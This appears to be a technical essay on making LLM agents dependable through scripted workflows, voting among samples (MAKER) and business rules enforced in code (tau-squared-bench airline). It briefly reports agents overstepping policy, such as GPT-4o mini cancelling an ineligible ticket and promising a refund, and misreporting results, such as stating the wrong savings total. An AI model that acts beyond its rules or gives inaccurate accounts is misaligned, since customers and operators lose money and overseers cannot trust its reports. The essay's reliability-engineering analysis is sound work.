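According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the older Agentforce called the model at least three times even in a simple conversation, to choose a topic, choose an action and write the reply. Two identical requests could take different paths, so a company could not show an auditor that it had followed a set process. In *Doomprompting Won't Get You Predictable AI Agents*, Salesforce says agents follow instructions 95% of the time and calls the other 5% a dealbreaker for order returns, but it gives no data for these figures.

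Outside reporting describes similar problems. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes one of them, Sanjna Parulekar, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Another executive, Madhav Thattai, disputed that the company had lost trust in the models, but he told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that they can be inconsistent in complex processes and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

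One customer, Vivint, found that its agent was not sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions, according to *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*. The article, which defends Salesforce's change of course, also reports that models began to omit steps when given more than eight instructions.

### One script, line by line

In Agent Script, an arrow (`->`) begins logic that runs as code, and a vertical bar (`|`) begins text for the model's prompt. Variables store facts such as whether the customer is verified. Actions call outside programs, and transitions move the conversation to another topic. Three dots in place of a value mean that the model fills it in from the conversation.

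A compiler turns the script into an *Agent Graph*, a machine-readable plan of the steps and the permitted moves between them. Salesforce's Atlas Reasoning Engine then follows the graph, running the logic as code and calling the model where a step contains prompt text.

The script below adapts an order-support example from *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) to the kettle shop. It omits the other topics and the definitions of variables and actions.

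```text
 1  start_agent router:
 2     reasoning:
 3        instructions: | Choose the tool that fits the message.
 4        actions:
 5           verify: @utils.transition to @topic.verification
 6              available when @variables.is_verified == False
 7           status: @utils.transition to @topic.order_status
 8              available when @variables.is_verified == True
 9           returns: @utils.transition to @topic.returns
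10              available when @variables.is_verified == True
11
12  topic order_status:
13     reasoning:
14        instructions: ->
15           if @variables.order_id != "" and @variables.shipping == "":
16              run @actions.get_order
17                 with order_id=@variables.order_id
18                 set @variables.shipping = @outputs.status
19           | Shipping status: {!@variables.shipping}. Tell the customer.
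20           | If it is blank, get the order number and save it.
21        actions:
22           save_number: @utils.setVariables
23              with order_id=...
```

| Lines | What happens | Fixed or model-decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Every message, not just the first, enters at the router | Fixed |
| 3 | The model picks a tool from those on offer | Model-decided |
| 4–10 | The engine offers `verify` to unverified customers, and `status` and `returns` to verified ones | Fixed |
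| 12–14 | The engine opens the chosen topic and starts its logic | Fixed |
| 15 | Code tests whether it has an order number but no status | Fixed |
| 16–18 | If so, code looks up the order and stores its status | Fixed |
| 19–20 | Code inserts the status into the prompt, and the model writes a reply or saves a number | Prompt fixed, response model-decided |
| 21–23 | The model decides which digits in the conversation are the order number | Model-decided |

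Suppose a verified customer writes, "Where is my kettle? It's order 48213." The model picks `status`. The order number is still blank, so code skips the lookup, and the model saves 48213. The engine runs a topic's instructions again after each tool call, and this time the test in line 15 succeeds. Code then fetches the order, and the model writes a reply with the order's status.

The `available when` conditions are hard constraints. When a tool's condition is false, the engine leaves the tool off the model's list, so the model can't call it. Developers can also enforce the order of steps with a check on each tool call. Either way, code has to set `is_verified`, and Salesforce warns developers not to let the model set such variables.

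A scripted workflow can still fail if its code checks the wrong thing. In Salesforce's *Agentforce Example*, the agent sends a verification code to an email address that the customer provides, so other code must check that the address belongs to the account. O'Reilly's *The price of adoption euphoria* reports that Meta's AI-assisted account recovery lacked such a check. Attackers asked for password resets to be sent to addresses they controlled and took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts.

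Salesforce's guide lists eight points at which Agentforce may call the model. The model can choose topics, choose actions, write replies, produce structured output, adapt text to a language or region, write progress messages and simulate actions during testing. It can also check whether a reply matches the retrieved data, so that check is probabilistic too. Code handles arithmetic, data fetching, conditions and transitions.

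Fixed steps can still be skipped or repeated unexpectedly. Code in the `after_reasoning` block runs after the model finishes, but the engine skips it when the model shows the customer an action's output that the developer marked as displayable. The `before_reasoning` block runs again after every tool call, so code there could issue a refund twice.

### The wrong branch and the wrong order number

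If the customer writes, "I sent the kettle back and heard nothing. Where is it?", she is probably asking about her return. But the model may pick `status`, and the agent then tells her that the shop delivered her kettle last week, even though every line of the script has run correctly. Shrivastava's router prompt makes this mistake more likely, because it tells the model to "make your best guess" when the request is unclear. A developer could instead add a tool for asking the customer what she means.

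The model can also save the wrong number. If the customer mentions orders 48213 and 48231 in one message, the model may save the one she isn't asking about, and code then fetches the wrong order. The script could pass her customer ID with the number so that the lookup rejects other people's orders, but that wouldn't catch this mistake, because both orders are hers.

The router runs on every message, so its errors add up over a conversation, as an agent's errors do over a long task. The system could choose each branch by a vote across several model calls, but an ambiguous message might cause errors in all of them.

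O'Reilly recommends comparing the model's choice with a separate signal. In its example, a customer asks to cancel a subscription and the agent proposes a 15% discount, which has the right form and is within the limit. A simple program that recognises cancellation requests would detect the conflict and stop the discount. The program works best when customers are direct, and it might miss one who writes that he is "considering" another supplier.

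### Tests against free-running agents

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba tested a stricter kind of workflow, in which an expert writes the whole procedure as a program and the model handles only jobs within the program's steps. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks. A plan passes if it meets the traveller's requests, such as a budget, and a set of commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. They compared the workflow with ReAct and several other methods, including ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents search, plan and check. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.

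| Method | Met all commonsense rules | Met all requests | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| ATLAS | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Fixed workflow | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The workflow's advantage came from the commonsense rules, many of which its code enforced. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on the traveller's requests, for which the team had written fewer checks.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The team counts only 11 broken commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but if 45.6% of the plans broke at least one, there must have been at least 456. The workflow's pass rates also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, although the team reports them for the 1,000-task test set.

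The team then tested whether the workflow won just because its program contained more rules. They added the same rules to the other agents' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The workflow scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0. The test is a good way to compare hard and soft constraints, but the scores don't fit their definition. Each should be the average of the percentage of commonsense rules met and the percentage of requests met. The workflow met 92.7% of the commonsense rules in the main test, which alone would contribute 46 points, more than its total score here. Code probably enforced the rules better than prompts, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

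Alibaba also uses such workflows to diagnose faults on its servers. One step takes a snapshot of a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. About six times a quarter, a snapshot was taken while the server was still handling users' requests. Alibaba added a check that blocks the snapshot until the server is out of service, and the count fell to zero. The check directly prevents the error, although this wasn't a controlled experiment.

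Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, tested a design in which the model first writes a plan as a list of tool calls. Code runs the calls, and a program checks the results for problems such as failed or empty searches. The model can revise the plan once before it writes the answer, so each question takes two or three model calls. Enabe compared this design with ReAct on 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, using four models. Both designs could search Wikipedia.

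Agents that planned first scored higher in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Their average lead was 27 points on one set of factual questions and 29 on another. They scored 12 points lower on algebra problems and 13 lower on HotPotQA, where later searches depend on earlier ones. For example, to find out where the director of *Inception* studied, an agent first has to find out who directed it.

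Enabe ran each combination once and warns that differences below about 10 points may be due to chance. The scoring also required answers to match the reference wording almost exactly. On one set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% with ReAct and 38% with a plan. It probably found some of the answers with ReAct but worded them differently, so part of the plan's lead may come from formatting.

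Neither study tested Agent Script, and independent tests of it seem to be lacking.

### What scripts cost

A script covers only the cases its author foresaw. Alibaba's workflow for diagnosing app crashes has no steps for one type of Android crash, so it stops and reports the gap. That is safer than guessing, but an engineer must then diagnose the crash.

Rigid rules can also block useful behaviour. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent that recommended competitors' software to customers. Salesforce prohibited the agent from mentioning any other company's product, but then it could no longer help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. This instruction covers more situations, but it is a soft constraint.

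Someone also has to write the branches. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions in a row allow 1,024 paths, and few teams would test them all. Qiu and colleagues report workflows of 87 to 332 lines of code. People wrote 53 workflows with a model's help, and more than 90% passed within five rounds of revision. To pass, a workflow had to satisfy its own checks on a simple test task and get a reviewer's approval, so passing shows little about how it handles unusual cases. Some of the others failed because the business rules contradicted each other.

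A script can also act on old data. Line 15 of the shop's script looks up an order only while the stored status is blank. If the parcel ships during the conversation, the agent keeps reporting the old status. If the customer asks about a second order, the model saves the new number, but the script skips the lookup because the status isn't blank, and the agent gives her the first order's status. Clearing the status whenever the order number changes would fix the second error, but fixing the first requires a fresh lookup for each question.

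Stale data does more damage when the agent acts on it. O'Reilly describes agents that decide from a snapshot and act after prices, stock or other facts have changed. Suppose the agent decides at 10:00 to refund a $40 kettle, a manager refunds the same order by phone at 10:02, and the agent's payment goes out at 10:05. The customer receives $80. To prevent this, the payment system has to check for an earlier refund and make the payment in one operation, so that nothing can change in between.

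Longer tasks leave more time for facts to change. In September 2026, Salesforce introduced software for agents that pursue goals over weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*).

### Whether better models make scripts unnecessary

If companies write scripts because models skip steps, a model that rarely skips them may not need a script, and it could handle cases that no script covers. Salesforce compares today's agents to interns and expects to loosen their scripts as they prove reliable.

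Both studies give this view some support. In Enabe's tests, GPT-4o mini scored higher with a plan than with ReAct on all six benchmarks, but GPT-5.4 did so on only three. On algebra, GPT-5.4 scored 32% with a plan and 78% with ReAct. The Alibaba workflow beat ATLAS by 17.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's models are stronger than any tested in these studies.

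O'Reilly replies that a better model still can't use information it never received or notice a change that happens after it decides. Having a model reason about a decision also costs more than using a line of code that could make it. Zhang (2026) found in *Harness as an Asset* that a stronger reasoning model could replace one of the three parts of a framework for enforcing engineering rules, but at roughly ten times the cost per trial. Some companies also have to prove that they followed a procedure, and Salesforce points out that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review.

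The reply is convincing for steps like the identity check, where a condition in code takes almost no work to add and enforces the check even when the model would have skipped it. It is weaker for steps that need judgement, such as deciding how to investigate a complaint, because a better model may handle them well without a script. Better models would also improve scripted agents, because they would choose the right branch and save the right order number more often.

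## Small steps and voting: a million-step puzzle solved without an error

A script can set the order of the steps, but the model can still get a step wrong, and over a long task even rare mistakes add up. One remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the answer it gives most often. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company, and at UT Austin used this idea to build a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they report that it completed a 1,048,575-move puzzle without a mistake.

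The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. Twenty disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

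### One call per move

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the program puts into the next prompt.

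The program draws answers for each move until one leads every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. The program discards any answer that is too long or malformed and draws another.

Voting is affordable only because the steps are small. Two samples of a single move usually match. When each sample contains a thousand moves, one slip anywhere makes them differ, so they almost never match. If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, the paper's cost formula implies that asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

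### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the samples are independent, and the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the wrong answer has n votes when the correct one wins, the correct one has n + k. Any particular sequence of these votes has probability pⁿ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ.

Swapping every vote in that sequence gives one that the wrong answer wins, with probability pⁿ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever n is, so the correct answer's total chance of winning exceeds the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of them must eventually win, so the two chances add up to 1, and therefore

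P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With k = 1 the first vote decides, and the formula gives p. A task of s steps succeeds only if the correct answer wins every vote, so its chance of success is this value to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.999, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,049 | practically zero |
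| 2 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the odds of a wrong move by 999, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the program needs barely more than three valid answers per move on average.

By the same formula, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer when p is below one half. If p is 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote with k = 3 is right 23% of the time, and one with k = 10 is right less than 2% of the time. In the earlier refund example, the format mask gave the right amount, $40, a 10% chance and the wrong amount, $50, a 90% chance. A vote with k = 3 would cut the chance of the right refund to about 0.1%.

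Real models can give more than two answers, which helps voting if the wrong answers are spread out. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct one will usually win the vote. Voting fails when some wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

### The run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on randomly chosen moves and found that error rates hardly changed as they added disks. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, had by far the lowest projected cost. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but the researchers found its hosting service less reliable.

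The target was a 95% chance of a flawless run, which required a lead of k = 3 votes. The formula gives this lead for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36% per move. For responses of ordinary length, gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. To check this, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But this sample is too small to rule out rare shared errors. If the true rate were three in 10,000, the test would still find none about 5% of the time, and the full million-step puzzle would contain about 300.

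In the full run, the program requested at least three answers in parallel for each move, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. Every move it chose was correct. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. The paper reports only one complete run, so the 95% success rate is predicted rather than measured.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read one list backwards and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk. It therefore moved disk 13 there, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top. Some of these answers put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the illegal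 move and may have helped the correct one win.

A few lines of code could have rejected both wrong answers by checking that no disk lay on a smaller one. MAKER's format check tested only whether the position listed each of the 20 disks exactly once, and both wrong answers passed.

### Malformed answers as a warning sign

Developers usually repair malformed answers or prevent them with constrained decoding. Meyerson and colleagues suspected that when a model gets the format wrong, it has often already made a mistake in its reasoning, which makes the content of its answer less trustworthy too.

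The researchers also suspected that long answers were more likely to be wrong, and the data support this. During the first two rounds of voting, they let responses run to 2,048 tokens to see what a limit of 750 would remove. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to roughly 10%. In one such response, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1, found three "legal" moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeatedly went over the rules until it reached the token limit.

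Long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding did more to reduce *shared errors*, where several samples get the same move wrong. If errors were independent, the researchers expected the first two answers to both be wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. With a high token limit, they found many more such moves, especially when a program repaired malformed answers. Discarding those answers lowered the count. The team did not run the whole puzzle with repaired answers, so voting might still have corrected the extra shared errors.

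A small correlation has a large effect at this scale. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two answers are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both rates are 0.001 and the errors are independent, two samples are both wrong on about one move in the million-move puzzle. With a correlation of 0.01, they are both wrong on about 12 moves.

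Constrained decoding would hide part of this warning sign, because it forces every answer into a valid format, even when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. A developer who uses it can still discard responses whose reasoning is too long.

### What the puzzle made easy

Ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan over a very long task. They supplied the plan and divided the task into steps. Each step had exactly one correct answer, so they could measure p in advance and the program could count votes by exact match.

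Few business tasks have all of these features. The shop can use voting for an order number, but two good replies to an angry customer will rarely match word for word. The shop also can't easily estimate p for a new kind of complaint, because someone first has to decide what the right response is.

The team also began testing a task whose steps were not laid out in advance, multiplying large numbers. Here gpt-4.1-mini had to propose how to split each problem, and further model calls voted on the proposals. With more votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, these problems still have exact answers that a calculator can give immediately.

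*The Six Sigma Agent*, by the software company Lyzr, applies the approach to tasks such as processing financial documents. It calculates that a vote among five models, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only 0.11% of the time. That figure assumes independent errors, and the paper also assumes that when models err, they rarely give the same wrong answer. If an ambiguous clause misleads most of the models in 1% of contracts, the vote will be wrong in about 1% of contracts no matter how many models vote.

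### Steps that most samples get wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the method with OpenAI's o4-mini on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of n red checkers and a row of n blue ones face each other across an empty cell, and the player must swap them by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even n = 13 needs only 195. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, each call made one move, and an answer was accepted once it led by three votes.

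| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Voting helped at first but stopped helping once the puzzle had grown by a few dozen moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. In those cases it usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, dropping one checker from a long run of identical ones.

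The Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help too, but they did not test it. If they are right, p depends on the model, the task and how the developer writes down the position.

Their own system, LEAD, accepts a move at once if all samples give the same one. Otherwise it asks the model for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the previous one, and takes a vote among the moves they give for the current step. The model often gets a hard move right when it reaches it partway through a sequence. LEAD uses about 7 million tokens per attempt for n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. It can't correct an error when all samples give the same wrong move.

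MAKER did not use LEAD's lookahead, but unlike the voting method in this test, it discarded suspicious answers. Discarding might have removed some of the miscopied boards, but it would not have removed a confident, well-formed mistake.

### How often errors are shared

Measurements on exam questions suggest that shared errors are common when a question is hard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 samples per question from several models, including the gpt-4.1-mini that MAKER used. The questions were four-option graduate-level science problems from the GPQA Diamond set. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1-mini's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% to 43% of the time without step-by-step reasoning, and 28% of the time with it. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figure was 48%.

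Some of that agreement came from the position of the answer options. Shuffling them lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy on 48 questions from 50% to 29%. A few questions may also have had wrong answer keys. Still, 45 matching answers out of 50 can easily be wrong on such questions, while the same agreement about a single disk is almost certainly right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the damage on the same benchmark with two small, older models. Voting among 64 samples gave a lower chance of a right answer than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by about three and four points because the gains on the other questions were larger, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the harm.

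Reasoning can reduce a model's errors while making voting less able to remove those that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 61% to 74%. But reasoning also cut, by a factor of 2.7, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

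Using several different models may make errors more independent. Pushkin and Abbé found that models differed in which checkers moves they got wrong, so a mixed group might do well at checkers. Mixing models looks less promising for questions of knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

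Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models are wrong also depends on how accurate each one is, so a more independent but less accurate partner may bring no improvement.

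Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.1%. No vote among these models could score above 94.8% on the 330 problems, since a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate of joint failure could be from about 3% to 8%.

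### Voting on an agent's actions

Agents that browse the web choose among actions that are less clearly defined than moves in a puzzle. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes tests of a program that sampled several candidate actions at each step and carried out the most common one. On one benchmark, WebArena-Lite, ten samples raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty brought no further gain. On another, Online-Mind2Web, twenty samples lowered it from 22.6% to 15.1%. A likely explanation, according to the paper, is that samples proposing the same action in different words split the vote. MAKER avoided this by requiring a fixed format for each move, but a program for open-ended tasks has to determine which actions are equivalent, and it may make mistakes.

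A developer can also run the agent on the whole task several times and choose the final answer by vote. According to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), this added at most two points of accuracy, because an early wrong action tended to lead different runs to the same wrong answer. It worked better to accept an answer only when the runs agreed, which raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 6 to 14 points. The agent then leaves the other tasks undone or passes them to a person.

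Before paying any refund, the shop's program could draw three proposals from the model and send the case to a manager unless all three name the same order and amount. It must compare the proposals before it runs any of them, or the customer might receive three refunds. This would catch many cases where the model swaps two order numbers by chance. But if the customer's message leads the model to the same wrong order all three times, the proposals will match and the shop will pay.

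## Business rules as code: the airline agent of τ²-bench

When a customer's message misleads the model in the same way every time, a check in code can catch the mistake but voting can't, provided the rule depends on facts that the program can look up. Airlines have many such rules, and researchers often use a benchmark called τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench") to test whether agents follow them. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the benchmark in 2025.

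The airline part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks and an invented database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each task, a second language model plays a customer, who may want something the airline forbids. The agent receives the airline's written policy in its prompt and has six tools that read the database and six that change it. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that a reference solution produces. In some tasks, the program also checks whether the agent told the customer a particular fact, such as a price.

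The best model on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard passed 80% of the airline tasks as of 20 November 2026. Failures can also come from the simulated customer or from faults in the tasks, rather than from the agent. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which the simulated customer made an error that prevented success. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks in the benchmark's first version. Later versions correct many of these faults.

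### The same rule in the prompt and in the tool

Under the policy, the agent must refuse a cancellation and transfer the customer to a human if "any portion of the flight has already been flown". Otherwise the agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason.

The cancellation tool enforces none of these rules, so they are soft constraints. The agent's policy includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". If the model tries to cancel the ticket of a passenger who has already landed, the tool cancels it and reports success.

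OpenRouter describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-4o mini to cancel a basic economy ticket that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The agent looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused.

A developer can put the rules into the tool instead. A simplified version might look like this:

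```python
def cancel_reservation(reservation_id, reason):
    r = database.find(reservation_id)
    if any(flight.has_departed for flight in r.flights):
        return "Refused: part of this trip has been flown. Transfer to a human."
    if not (r.booked_within_24_hours
            or r.cancelled_by_airline
            or r.cabin == "business"
            or (r.insured and reason in ["health", "weather"])):
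        return "Refused: this ticket does not qualify for cancellation."
    database.cancel(r)
    return "Cancelled."
```

The model can still attempt a forbidden cancellation, but the tool will reject it whatever the customer wrote. The tool reads the departure, the booking time, the cabin and the insurance from the airline's records, but the model supplies the reason for cancelling. If an insured customer has simply changed his plans and the model enters "health", the tool cancels the ticket.

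In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four checks to the airline tasks, including one on cancellations. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time.

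Without such checks, an airline may not notice the violations. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The checks helped little on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. For example, the retail tools block the cancellation of an order that is no longer pending.

If one of the team's checks crashes, their program lets the call through. This prevents a bug in the check from blocking legitimate requests, but it also leaves the rule unenforced for that call. An airline that wanted to guarantee enforcement would have to refuse the call when the check crashes.

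### Benchmarks without rules

Someone has to state a rule before anyone can turn it into code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. In 61% of the benchmarks, the agent received no safety or security rules at all. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, and the researchers could not classify the other five.

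In the AgentHarm benchmark, the correct response to a request to forge a passport is to refuse, although the instructions include no rule that safety outranks the user's request. Most people would agree with that, but other correct responses are harder to guess. CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents for sales software, has one task where the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, because answering would violate privacy. In another task, the agent should answer almost the same question, and no single rule fits both tasks.

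Five of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements have rules that apply across all of an agent's tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job. An airline agent has a dozen tools, so a developer can go through them and list what each must not do, which is much harder for an agent that controls a whole computer. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents lack such general rules. The review covers what researchers test, and airlines and banks may have more precise rules of their own.

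### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues then judged whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement in three policies: the airline policy from τ²-bench, the policy for an in-car voice assistant from CAR-bench, and a policy that language models wrote for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. Many sentences in these policies only give information. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, 69 of the airline policy's 120 sentences were out of scope for this or similar reasons.

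| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The researchers considered six kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| Argument and record validation | Before cancelling a ticket, compare the customer's ID with the ticket owner's |
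| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Order rule | Block all other tools until the login tool has succeeded |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details out of the model's context |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Fixed response template | After a cancellation, show a prewritten summary instead of the model's own text |

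The check for flown flights is of the first kind, which was enough on its own for 61 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Order rules and information flow take more engineering. To enforce an order rule, the program has to remember what has already happened in the conversation, and to control information flow, it has to track where data came from and where it goes. Only five requirements, all in the medical policy, needed either of these. The other 88 (95%) needed only simple checks.

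The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. If the model asks for this confirmation, it may take "Yes, but what would it cost?" as consent. If the program instead shows a button and runs the tool only after the customer presses it, the model can't skip the confirmation or misread the answer. The customer may still press the button without reading, as many of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

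Fixed templates help when the agent acts correctly but reports the result wrongly. In one of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o mini correctly moved five reservations from business class to economy but told the customer he had saved $14,965 instead of the actual $23,553. A template that took the refund amounts from the database and added them up in code would have given the right total.

### Four kinds of rule that code can't enforce

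Hong and colleagues found no way to enforce the other 33 requirements as written, and they describe four recurring kinds.

Some rules concern tone or manner. A medical assistant may have to stay neutral, and code cannot reliably test for neutrality. Other rules forbid the agent from making things up. The airline agent may give a customer only information that the customer or the agent's tools provided, so a checker would have to decide whether each sentence follows from that information. Templates can replace a few routine messages, but the model writes the rest of the conversation.

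A third kind of rule requires the agent to follow a procedure. When booking a flight, the agent should ask who the customer is before it asks about the trip. Code can block a tool until another tool has run, but both steps here are questions in a conversation, and the model determines their order.

The fourth kind requires common sense. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks" for it. A customer who writes "Your delay cost me a night in a hotel" may be asking for money or just complaining. Code can't tell which, but it can enforce the amount and the eligibility rules. A certificate for a cancelled flight is worth $100 per passenger, and an ordinary member who flies economy without insurance can't have one.

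A developer can sometimes reword a rule so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The customer who wrote about the hotel would get nothing unless he happened to reply with that one word. The agent could tell him to type it, but that would amount to offering compensation. The earlier version of the paper suggests unlocking the tool once the customer mentions the word. This is easier for customers, but the sentence "I don't want compensation, I want to get home" would also unlock it.

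Both reworded versions of the rule block only the tool, so the model could still offer compensation in a message. The original rule covered what the agent tells customers as well as what it pays them.

The booking procedure needs a stricter design. The developer can split the job between two agents, one that collects the customer's details and another that starts only afterwards and asks about the trip. This guarantees the order, but a customer who begins with "Two seats to Philadelphia on Friday" may have to repeat the request because the first agent does not use that information.

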